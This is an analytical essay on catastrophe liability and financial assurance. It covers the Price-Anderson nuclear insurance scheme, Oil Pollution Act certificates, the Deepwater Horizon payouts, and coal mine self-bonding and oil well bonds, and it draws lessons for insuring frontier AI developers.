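Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954, but they could not buy enough insurance to feel safe using it. A major accident could have used up all the cover on sale and left the companies to pay the rest, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Insurers had no past accidents to base premiums on, and there would be few reactors to share the cost of a disaster. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. By pooling their capital they raised $60 million for nuclear power, still far less than a bad accident might cost.

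Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress in 1957, and again at later renewals, that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. They stood to benefit from a limit, but Congress accepted their argument. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the reasoning was that the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive and hold back nuclear development.

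Under the 1957 law, the operator's insurance paid the first $60 million and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody owed anything beyond that $560 million, which is about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Congress later reduced the government's share as private cover grew. In 1975 it required operators to help pay for one another's accidents, and by November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, private money covered the whole $560 million. The limit for large reactors has since risen with the private funds available, and taxpayers no longer guarantee any fixed part of it.

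### Who pays, and in what order

If an accident at an American reactor did $20 billion of harm to the public, the site's liability policy would pay the first $500 million. The law requires as much coverage as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so the requirement would fall if all insurers offered less. The act's text, as OpenJurist reproduces it, also allows self-insurance or other proof of financial responsibility, but operators have always bought policies. The policy for a site with one reactor cost about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

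If damages exceeded the site's own insurance policy, every operator would owe a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The scheme covers 95 reactors, including one that has closed, so the premiums would raise $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge could bring the payment to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the surcharge and the site's own policy, at about $16.3 billion.

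Nobody would owe the remaining $3.7 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay it, and the act does not say where the money would come from.

Victims might also wait years for the retrospective premiums, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay in full. Once payments passed 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for distributing the money. The cost of investigating and defending claims comes out of the same funds.

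The yearly limit exists because the scheme depends on operators staying solvent. Arceneaux and colleagues concluded from a sample of owners' accounts that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. Above $50 million, smaller owners and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. If some operators defaulted, the insurers would advance up to $30 million for one accident and recover it later.

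Private insurers provide only about 3 per cent of the cover, and their share has not kept up with inflation. Their limit was $60 million in 1957, equivalent to $546 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million in 2019. Total cover grew because operators agreed to pay more towards the cost of one another's accidents, and it will shrink if reactors close faster than new ones open. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the arrangement, objects that operators can buy far more cover for damage to their own plants and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to the public.

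In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recommended only ten more years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

### One payer, and no need to prove fault

Price-Anderson channels the cost of an accident to the operator. The operator's policy also covers anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, such as the reactor's designer or a parts supplier, except the federal government. Victims know where to claim, and suppliers do not need their own nuclear cover. Channelling also lets insurers offer more cover. If every supplier bought a policy, one accident could lead to claims on many policies, and insurers would have to keep each one small. Ordinary American property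 and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The drawback is that a supplier has little to fear from a claim over a faulty valve, so the operator that buys the valve, or the regulator that inspects it, has to insist on a good one.

Since 1966 the law has also made it easier for victims to claim after a severe accident. If the NRC finds that an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" has happened, operators and insurers give up most of their legal defences. Victims then have to show only that they suffered injury or damage, how much it is worth in money, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it. This amounts to strict liability for the worst accidents. Causation can still be very hard to prove, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and the victim may never learn how large the dose was.

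### What insurers do at the plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) writes all the liability policies. It is a joint underwriting association whose members, 23 insurance companies in 2019, each take a share of the premiums and losses. Its engineers inspect plants to collect information for setting premiums and to recommend ways to reduce losses, as described in ANI's *Engineering for Safety*.

American Nuclear Insurers has too few accidents on record to calculate premiums statistically, so its underwriters use judgement. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. To assess the operating history, they compare the reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of every other insured reactor, then raise or lower the premium accordingly.

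Insurance premiums give operators only a weak financial reason to be careful. Size and location usually affect the premium most, and the operator of an existing plant can hardly change either. Premiums are also small compared with the cost of generating electricity. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* calculates that an extra $6 million a year in premiums would add 1 per cent to the average cost of electricity from a new reactor. At that rate, if a bad record doubled a $1.1 million premium, the cost would rise by about a fifth of 1 per cent.

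ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refunds part of it ten years later. By 2018 it had returned more than $782 million, about 62 per cent of the reserve premiums that policyholders paid up to 2008. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an operator benefits as much from other operators' care as from its own.

Retrospective premiums, which provide about 97 per cent of the cover, do not vary with risk. Every operator owes the same amount per reactor, whoever caused the accident. Operators do have a reason to worry about one another's safety, since one operator's carelessness could cost each of the others up to $165.9 million per reactor.

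Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by nuclear plant operators, and it mainly insures their own plants. The NRC requires every site to have at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and decontaminating a reactor after an accident, and only NEIL currently sells it. If NEIL needs more money, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. It has never done so, but members must keep an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral in case it does. NEIL also employs its own loss-prevention staff, supported by a panel of nuclear engineers.

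A mutual that covers the plant can lose more in a meltdown than an insurer that covers the public. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. NEIL also shares ANI's risk, and in 2019 it took on 27 per cent of the liability under each ANI policy. Because the operators own NEIL, they were insuring part of even the private layer themselves.

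### Separating insurers from the regulator and the peer reviewers

The NRC decides whether a reactor may operate, and it can order changes. It has built its own risk models for every operating reactor. Its inspectors recorded 422 findings in 2019, nearly all of very low significance. After the Fukushima accident, it ordered stronger vents for reactors with containment designs similar to Fukushima's, and water-level instruments for every spent fuel pool.

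After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-review body, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how INPO once took warnings a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. ANI's premium adjustments could hardly have put as much pressure on the managers.

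Insurance does support INPO's power, however. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, and it is the only insurer that sells the on-site cover the NRC demands, so an operator that left INPO would lose access to that cover. This may be the insurers' most useful contribution to safety, although it works only because the law makes the cover compulsory.

ANI's monopoly also means that no rival can undercut it with a less demanding policy. Trout adds that ANI can advise its clients on safety without worrying that competitors will copy the advice.

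The timing suggests that insurers were not the main source of improvement. They had covered American reactors for two decades when Three Mile Island melted down, and INPO and compulsory clean-up cover came only after the accident. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. It may be impossible to divide the credit precisely, since operators have dealt with all these bodies at once since 1979.

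### What Three Mile Island cost the insurers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 released very little radiation and caused no detectable health effects. The insurers had $140 million of cover available. They opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

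The insurers later settled a class action for economic losses near the plant, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. In all they paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. No American nuclear accident, including this one, has exhausted the operator's own policy, so operators have never had to pay the retrospective premiums that make up nearly all of today's cover.

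Claimants have fared less well in the wider record. From 1957 to 2018, ANI handled claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, of which roughly $371 million went on expenses. Claimants received about 29 per cent of the total, compared with 42 per cent in the general survey of lawsuits that Shavell cites. ANI replies that most of the class actions had no legal basis and that an expensive defence was what showed this. Many claimants alleged that low doses of radiation over years had made them ill, and they would still have had to prove the cause under the waiver of defences.

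### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan puts no limit on what an operator owes, but the private cover it required was only about $1.1 billion in 2019 dollars. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO)'s Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put a broader set of costs, including replacement electricity and lost reputation, above $200 billion.

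TEPCO needed state support to pay compensation. The government created an institution to speed up the payments and backed it with bonds worth 5 trillion yen, about $60 billion at the time. Other nuclear companies also contributed. In return, TEPCO agreed to cut costs as far as it could, cooperate with an investigation of its management and not cap compensation.

The American scheme would provide $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. For a disaster at three reactors on one site, the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a separate round of retrospective premiums for each release. That limit is about half of what the Japanese public lost. Each operator would owe nearly $500 million per reactor in total. If the yearly limit applied separately to each release, an operator would pay about $74 million per reactor a year, more than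 Arceneaux and colleagues think some owners can afford.

TEPCO had unlimited liability for the Fukushima accident but not enough money to cover it, so Japan's government had to step in during the crisis. The United States has arranged more private money in advance than any other country, but Congress would also have to decide whether to step in after an accident that large.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

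Supporters of Price-Anderson say it guarantees money for victims at little cost to taxpayers. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* adds that investors need certainty about liability. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk of damage above it. In 2002 an official of the same institute told a Senate subcommittee that there was no federal subsidy, because the price of electricity already included the cost of the required cover. Heyes (2002), in the magazine *Regulation*, replies that this ignores the cover operators do not have to buy. If the government promised to pay for a driver's crashes, the driver would be better off even in a year without one. The NRC concluded in 1983 that the liability limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy.

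Heyes's argument is stronger, but nobody has measured the subsidy reliably. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from the premiums operators paid for limited cover to the price of full cover. Their estimates ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. According to Grist, the federal Energy Information Administration estimated a similar figure, about $30 million in 1991 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and a co-author found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the existing insurance arrangements, and correcting the error cut the estimates to about a tenth.

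Heyes later warned readers not to trust either result, his own included, because both assume that the insurer knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly. He thinks no insurer knows the true risk.

The Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies instead of premiums to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Its analysis included a $500 billion accident that would happen three times in 100 million years. That adds only $15,000 a year on average, so most of the $600,000 presumably comes from smaller, more likely accidents.

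Operators' own studies give similarly low figures for the subsidy. Arceneaux and colleagues collected studies from five plants. The most expensive accident in them, at the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, would do $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant and has a chance of about one in 140,000 a year. About $40 billion of that damage is above today's limit. Multiplied by the accident's probability, this gives a subsidy of roughly $290,000 a year for this one kind of accident. If the accident were ten times as likely, the subsidy would be ten times as large, and there have been too few meltdowns to settle which probability is right.

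Defenders of the cap also argue that it changes little, because a bankrupt operator stops paying anyway. Trout agrees and argues that a cap well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability. This is probably true for victims, since $16.3 billion is more than many operators could raise alone.

The reply is much weaker on incentives, because the operator that causes an accident does not pay the $16.3 billion itself. Without Price-Anderson, a company with ten reactors and $30 billion in assets could lose everything after a disaster at one plant. The Act limits what it owes for harm to the public to at most about $1.7 billion in retrospective premiums. The company would also lose the plant and much of its reputation, so it has strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, but not to spend extra on keeping the radiation from reaching a nearby city.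 A subsidiary with one reactor and few other assets is judgment-proof with or without the cap, so the cap barely changes its incentives. Heyes concludes that the cap shifts responsibility for safety back to the NRC, and he is sceptical of relying on regulators that much.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

Trout sees nuclear insurance as a successful precedent for AI, and developers' liability could follow a similar pattern. But AI lacks several features that made the nuclear scheme workable.

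American operators run 94 reactors of two basic types, and most reactors operate for decades. ANI can compare each reactor with the rest and wait ten years before deciding how much premium to return. A frontier developer may replace its leading model within months, and the new one may have abilities that nobody has insured before. Far fewer companies could also share a loss. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five developers, and the developer that caused the accident might be unable to pay its part.

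A reactor accident also has physical limits. The plant holds a known amount of radioactive material in a known place, and underwriters can count the people and property nearby, although Fukushima showed that the losses can still be far larger than the insurance. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, run in many places at once, and a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them, so an underwriter cannot define a geographic area that contains everyone the model might harm.

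Insurers have never had to decide whether a reactor was safe enough to operate, and this is the most important difference for AI policy. The NRC and its predecessor made that decision, and ANI bases a reactor's premium partly on its regulatory record. The nuclear experience therefore cannot show that insurance would work in place of approval, and Trout does not claim that it could fully replace regulation. An insurer of frontier AI would have no licensing record to consult and would have to judge the models' safety largely for itself.

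## What oil-spill rules and mining bonds have done

American nuclear insurers have had one serious accident to pay for since 1957. Oil spills and abandoned mines are much more common, so the schemes that cover them have been tested more often. In oil shipping, the established insurers refused to provide the guarantees the law required. In coal mining, states accepted companies' own balance sheets as security, and then three of the largest companies went bankrupt within nine months of each other.

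### Who pays for an oil spill

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The Act makes the party responsible for a spill, usually the ship's owner or operator, or the company leasing an offshore site, pay for clean-up, damage to natural resources and economic losses such as a fishing crew's lost earnings. Liability is strict, and the defences are an act of God, an act of war and the acts of certain third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

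Most ships above 300 gross tons must also carry a certificate of financial responsibility. The U.S. Coast Guard issues one to operators that have shown they can pay up to their liability limit, according to its *About Vessel Certification*. It accepts the usual instruments as proof, including self-insurance, and can turn away a ship without a certificate.

A ship's liability limit depends on its size. For most ships other than oil tankers, it is $1,300 per gross ton or $1,076,000, whichever is greater, according to West P&I's *Trading to the USA*. The operator of a 50,000-ton cargo ship would therefore need to prove it can pay $65 million. Tankers have higher limits. The operator of an offshore facility, such as a drilling platform, owes the whole cost of clean-up, and the Act limits only what it owes for other damages, a cap that was $75 million in 1990.

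The liability limits do not apply if the responsible party caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule, or if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the clean-up. The exception for broken rules is wide, because investigators of a large accident will often find that somebody broke one. Careful operators can rely on their limits more than careless ones can, so the Act keeps some of the deterrence that a flat cap would remove.

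### The insurers' refusal in 1994

Most ocean-going ships buy their pollution cover from shipowners' mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. In the mid-1990s a tanker typically had $500 million of this cover and could buy $200 million more. The clubs had a very good record of paying for spills. But when the U.S. Coast Guard (1994) published rules requiring new certificates from 28 December of that year, the clubs refused to sign the guarantees for them.

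The insurance clubs objected mainly to a provision of the Act called direct action, which lets victims and the government claim straight from whoever guaranteed the certificate. Normally, victims claim against a club's member, and the club reimburses the member. The clubs feared that under direct action an American court might hold them liable without limit. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, told Congress at a 1996 hearing that he thought the statute clearly protected a guarantor above the guaranteed amount (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). In its final rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996), the U.S. Coast Guard added that shipowners' fear of owing the total cost of a spill came from the Act and had nothing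 to do with the certificates.

Insurers also disliked losing their usual defences. Richard Hobbie, president of the Water Quality Insurance Syndicate, which covered many American barges, told the committee that an owner might declare a simple deck barge and pay $100 or $200 for cover. If the barge turned out to be full of black oil and broke in half, the syndicate would owe the government $10 million even though the owner had lied. The Coast Guard had considered allowing such defences but decided that they would leave victims unprotected. Both sides had a point, but the rule does give insurers a reason to inspect a barge before covering it.

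In *OPA 90* (1994), a notice sent to members about three weeks before the deadline, West P&I's managers said their lawyers were concerned about even confirming to another guarantor that a ship was insured, because a court might take the confirmation as a reason to make the club pay. The board allowed limited confirmations only after the Coast Guard had stated in writing that they would not make a club a guarantor.

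Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* warned that the clubs' refusal could disrupt U.S. oil imports. A barge spill off San Juan earlier in 1994 had shown why the government wanted guarantees. According to MarineLink's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*, the barge's owner reportedly had nowhere near enough money to pay for the spill.

### Guarantors that took on little risk

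Two new specialised insurers filled the gap, offering acceptable guarantees only two weeks before the rules took effect, according to a report published by the offshore safety regulator BSEE. The deadline passed with no visible disruption to oil supplies. The Coast Guard had forecast that the certificates could cost the industry up to $450 million a year, but Sheehan put the actual figure at about $70 million.

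West's notice describes three guarantees sold to shipowners. Firstline, backed by the reinsurer Stockton Re, would guarantee up to $300 million, but the owner had to repay anything it paid out immediately and in full, and Firstline sold no insurance against that debt. Shoreline, a mutual, also guaranteed up to $300 million and added a layer of insurance that began where the club's cover ended. The third, OPACLUB, offered $100 million backed by a bond. Each member had to supply a letter of credit worth $20 per gross ton of tanker, up to $20 million per fleet, and the other members would share any loss that the spiller could not repay.

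Shoreline and Firstline accepted only ships that already belonged to a P&I club. The club would pay for an ordinary spill, and the guarantor would pay if the club refused or failed. Svein Ringbakken of Intertanko, an association of independent tanker owners, called this "phantom insurance" because it fell within cover that owners had already bought. Another industry witness had heard of only one case in eighteen months in which anyone might claim on a guarantee.

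The guarantee still helped victims, who no longer depended on a club's goodwill, but it did much less for safety. Firstline listed a minimum charge of $25,000 for each of a tanker's first 20 calls at American ports in a year, with 15 per cent off for a double hull. Twenty calls would therefore cost at least $500,000, or $425,000 with the safer hull. Beyond that discount, Firstline, like any surety, had reason to check whether the owner or its club could repay it, but little reason to check how well the crew was trained.

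The charge also favoured large companies. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million firm that ferried oil ashore from big tankers in the Gulf of Mexico, paid more than $1 million for certificates in 1995. A competitor with enough assets to self-insure did not pay this fee. Winthrop Wyman, Petrolink's vice chairman, argued that the money would have prevented more spills if the firm had spent it on training and inspections. Wyman had an interest in the matter, but he identified a real drawback of making firms buy guarantees from companies that do not monitor them.

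Hobbie's syndicate behaved more like the insurer in Shavell's model. After the Act increased what spillers could owe, the syndicate raised premiums by about 50 per cent for fishing vessels and by 600 to 700 per cent for the riskiest classes. When a barge that it insured spilled oil off Rhode Island in January 1996, it promptly paid for the clean-up and opened a claims office. Sheehan said Coast Guard inspectors were finding better-maintained ships, but he could not say how much of the improvement came from the certificates, because the Act had also ordered a phase-out of single-hulled tankers and required spill-response plans.

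The clubs never agreed to issue the guarantees, and the main ones still do not provide American certificates. In November 1996 the managers of three clubs helped to set up a separate guarantor, the Shipowners Insurance and Guaranty Company, as UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998) records. It had $25 million of capital and existed solely to issue these guarantees, according to Gard's *US Pollution Certificates of Financial Responsibility (COFRs)* (1996). Insurance Insider's *Oil Pollution Act market retreats over stance of US Coast Guard* reports that several of the insurers that replaced the clubs left this line of business in London after the Coast Guard tried to claim compensation under policies from more than one year.

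Weil expects a dangerous AI developer to slow down if an insurer refuses to cover it. In shipping, the insurers that knew the most about the ships refused to provide guarantees, but the ships kept sailing on guarantees from companies that bore little of the risk. The insurers objected to the legal terms, not to the ships, so the episode does not show that somebody will always guarantee an operator that every insurer thinks reckless. It does mean that a law for AI would have to state whether a guarantee counts when the developer must repay the guarantor in full.

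### How the offshore requirement shrank

For offshore platforms, however, the industry persuaded Congress to lower the requirement before it took effect. A 1978 law had required $35 million of cover. The 1990 Act raised this to $150 million, according to a Minerals Management Service notice of the time. Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS Seeks OPA Damage Control* (1993) reported that producers warned the new figure would force many small operators to stop work, and that insurers said they could not cover every offshore project at that level. Oil & Gas Journal's *Crippling Burden Seen in OPA* reported that the National Petroleum Council, an advisory body, said the rule might also apply to onshore refineries and terminals, and that only some of the largest companies could self-insure.

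In 1996 Congress amended the Act, returning the minimum to $35 million in federal waters and setting it at $10 million in state waters. Regulators could require up to $150 million where the risk justified it. Minerals Management Service's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Offshore Facilities* (1997) shows how the agency turned this range into a scale of required amounts. Its model put the average cost of cleanup and compensation at about $900 per barrel spilled, in 1993 dollars. The agency rounded this to $1,000 and multiplied it by the largest spill in each size band.

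BOEM, the bureau that now runs the scheme, gives the same amounts for federal waters in *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*.

| Worst-case spill, in barrels | Cover required |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 and up to 70,000 | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 and up to 105,000 | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 | $150 million |

Inflation has eroded these amounts more than lobbying did. If Congress had linked the 1978 figure of $35 million to consumer prices, the minimum would have reached about $157 million by 2022, which is above today's maximum. A company with many platforms also has to show financial responsibility only for the highest amount that applies to any one of them, so another platform makes a spill more likely but may not increase the amount required.

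The Act required the government to adjust the cap on damages for inflation at least every three years, but the government took 24 years to make the first adjustment for offshore facilities. A Federal Register (2014) notice then raised the cap from $75 million to $133.65 million. BOEM later increased it from $137.66 million to $167.8 million to reflect price rises up to 2022. Neither change affected the cover that operators must show, because the Act allows an increase in cover only on evidence of greater risk, not inflation. For ships, the required cover rises with their liability limits. The operator of a small platform may now owe $167.8 million in damages, plus the full cost of the clean-up, but only has to prove that it can pay $35 million.

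### Why BP paid more than the law required

In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 workers, and a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico released more than 100 million gallons of oil. BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. The damages cap was still $75 million, and no operator had to show more than $150 million of cover, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of what the spill cost. Under the agency's own formula of $1,000 a barrel, a spill of that size (at least 2.4 million barrels) would have meant at least $2.4 billion of cover.

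BP paid as much as it did partly because the cap never applied to clean-up, and partly because it waived the cap on other claims. In October 2010 it told the court that it had chosen to waive the limit, that it had already paid claims many times over it, and that it denied any gross negligence (BP, 2010). Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reports that the Obama administration had been pressing the company hard and that BP had agreed to set up a $20 billion compensation fund.

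Waiving the liability cap probably cost BP less than it seems. The cap would not have applied anyway if BP was found to have been grossly negligent or to have broken a safety rule, and in 2014 the judge did find gross negligence. The cap also gave no protection against fines. BP had many other leases in the Gulf, so it had strong reason to stay on good terms with the government that granted them.

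Above all, BP could afford to pay. Its statement to the court named three other responsible parties, Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX, which had not expressly waived their liability limits. The Congressional Research Service observes that a similar spill by different companies might turn out differently. At the time, the federal oil-spill fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one incident. If a small operator with $150 million of insurance and few other assets had drilled the same well, its insurance and the fund together would have covered less than 2 per cent of the eventual cost. A very rich company paid for Deepwater Horizon under pressure, and the required financial assurance played almost no part, though the case is sometimes taken as evidence that the polluter pays.

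### A fund that every barrel pays for

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when a responsible party has reached its liability limit, cannot pay or cannot be found. In the fund's early years, half the cases that drew on it were "mystery" spills with no known source. The fund also lets the government start a clean-up before blame is settled and then try to recover the money from the spiller. A responsible party that pays more than its limit can ask the fund for the difference.

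Most of the fund's money has come from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, which began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and later rose to 9 cents. Every barrel was taxed at the same rate, so the fund gives companies no more reason to take care than the state funds for underground fuel tanks that Boyd criticised. The fund also reimburses spillers for losses above their liability limit, although the limit does not apply if they were grossly negligent.

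Congress has let the tax lapse repeatedly. It expired at the end of 1994, and the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million by the time collection resumed in 2006. The tax lapsed again for all of 2019 and expired once more on 31 December 2025. The IRS therefore reduced the combined federal tax on a barrel from 27 cents to 18 cents for 2026, and the remaining 18 cents goes to a separate fund for hazardous waste sites. Crude oil made from oil sands has been exempt from the tax since a 2011 ruling, but the fund must still cover spills of it.

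The lapse in 2025 matters less than the earlier ones because the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had been spending in a typical recent year. The ceiling on spending for a single incident, which Congress raised to $1.5 billion in a defence act for 2023, is a more serious constraint. It stops one disaster from emptying the fund, but it also means that the fund could not pay for a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, whatever its balance.

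### Bonds for restoring coal mines

A surface coal mining company knows before it starts that the land will have to be restored. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires the company to post a bond before it receives a permit. The regulator, usually a state agency, sets the bond at what the agency would have to spend to finish the approved reclamation plan if the company disappeared.

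The estimate is based on the point when the mine would cost the most to restore, typically when the pit is at its largest. Engineers work out how much earth the agency's contractor would have to move, which buildings it would demolish and how many acres it would replant. They price each task, then add the contractor's overheads and an allowance for contingencies. For a hypothetical mine, moving 8 million cubic yards at $2 each costs $16 million, demolition costs $2 million, and replanting 800 acres at $2,500 an acre costs $2 million. Adding a quarter for overheads and contingencies brings the bond to $25 million. The regulator has to revise the figure if the mined area or the cost of restoring it changes, which the offshore oil scheme does not require.

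The company gets the bond back in stages. Once it has refilled and graded the land and controlled the drainage, the regulator may release up to 60 per cent, or $15 million in the example. When plants are established, the regulator keeps only what a third party would need to replant the site, here about $2.5 million. It returns the last part after a waiting period of five years in wet regions and ten in dry ones, to make sure the vegetation survives. The public can object before each release, and inspectors visit the site.

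This is close to the refundable bond that Perrings wanted, and it can work because an inspector can see whether plants have grown back on a hillside. The regulator also has almost all the information needed to estimate the cost, because the work is certain to be needed, it happens in one place, and contractors quote prices for it every week. The cost of an accident is much harder to estimate. In March 2011, almost a year after the Gulf spill, BP estimated its total cost at about $41 billion (Ramseur 2011, *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*). The final payments were far higher, even after allowing for inflation. A regulator setting a bond before the spill could hardly have made a better estimate than BP did after the well had blown out.

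Some closed mines leak acidic water that somebody has to treat for decades, perhaps permanently. A bond based on the cost of regrading and replanting the land does not cover water treatment, and regulators have found treatment costs much harder to predict. Most of the harm people fear from frontier AI resembles these leaks or oil-well blowouts more than it resembles the routine work of restoring land.

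### How self-bonding failed

The 1977 Act lets states accept a company's own promise, called a self-bond, in place of a surety or a deposit if the company has a record of solvency. Under the federal rules, a company could qualify with a credit rating of A or better. It could also qualify with a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times its current liabilities. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. If it stopped meeting the test, it had 90 days to find another bond.

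Large companies with low-cost mines in Wyoming made heavy use of self-bonds, which required no payment to a surety and tied up no cash. Several of them had borrowed to buy competitors in 2011, when coal prices were high. Cheap natural gas then replaced much of the coal used in power stations, and demand for steelmaking coal weakened too.

Alpha Natural Resources was the first of the three coal companies to fail. Wyoming told the company in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to replace its self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the deadline. Arch Coal followed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April. Together the three had more than $2 billion of self-bonds across the country.

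In Wyoming alone, the state had accepted self-bonds of $411 million from Alpha, $486 million from Arch and $728 million from Peabody. Revoking the companies' permits would have closed the mines and left the state with the clean-up and no money to do it. The state instead settled for a high-priority claim on part of each company's assets, worth about $61 million from Alpha, $75 million from Arch and $127 million from Peabody. Together, these claims covered roughly 16% of the self-bonds.

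Taxpayers were lucky not to have to restore those mines. The mines kept working during the bankruptcies, and the reorganised companies, or the buyers of their mines, replaced the self-bonds with bonds from outside sureties. But for many months the self-bonds were unsecured debts of bankrupt companies, which is the situation a bond is supposed to prevent.

The test failed partly because of how companies could apply it. Peabody's promises rested on the accounts of a subsidiary that looked healthier than the parent. A better accounting rule would have prevented that, but it would not have fixed the deeper problem that a coal company's net worth and its willingness to keep a mine open and restore it both depend on the price of coal. When the price collapsed, the state's security lost its value just as the state became likely to need it, and this happened at every self-bonded company at once.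 The 90-day rule could not help, because it sent companies to the sureties at the worst time.

A frontier AI developer that relied on its own assets would have the same weakness. Much of its worth comes from its models, computing equipment and investors' confidence in the industry, and a catastrophe caused by one developer could reduce the worth of every developer. A pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner's risks, would have the same problem if it invested in its owner's business. This supports Trout's view that captives should not count towards an AI insurance mandate.

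In 2016 the federal Office of Surface Mining advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds and began planning stricter rules. The next administration withdrew the advice in 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding.

Shared funds have not been a safe alternative. West Virginia caps each mine's bond at $5,000 an acre, which may be much less than restoration costs, and relies on a state fund for the rest. A tax on every ton of coal mined supplies the fund, so its income falls when the industry shrinks and more companies fail. When ERP Environmental Fund, a company with more than 100 mining permits, ran out of money in 2020, the state asked a court to appoint a receiver to manage the sites because it feared that taking them over would overwhelm the state's fund.

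### Wells that cost more to plug than the bond is worth

An old oil or gas well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater unless it is plugged with cement. The cost of plugging is nearly as predictable as the cost of grading a mine, so governments had the information they needed to set adequate bonds. They have still kept well bonds far too low for decades, for political reasons.

From 1960, the Bureau of Land Management required a $10,000 bond for a single oil and gas lease on federal land. From 1951, a company could cover all its federal leases in one state with a $25,000 bond, or all those in the country with a $150,000 bond. These amounts stayed the same for more than sixty years. GAO calculated in 2019 that the bureau held bonds averaging about $2,100 per well, while plugging a well and restoring its site cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. An operator with an exhausted well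 therefore saves money by abandoning it and forfeiting the bond. In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion of public money to deal with abandoned wells across the country.

The bureau raised the amounts in April 2024, to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished the nationwide bond. For a single lease the increase more than made up for inflation, since $10,000 in 1960 was equivalent to about $106,000 in 2024. A statewide bond still does not grow with the number of wells, so an operator with 100 wells in one state would have $5,000 of cover for each, while the bureau put the average cost of plugging and restoration at $71,000 a well. Small bonds do not pay for that work, though they can still influence which companies stay in the business, as they appear to have done in Texas.

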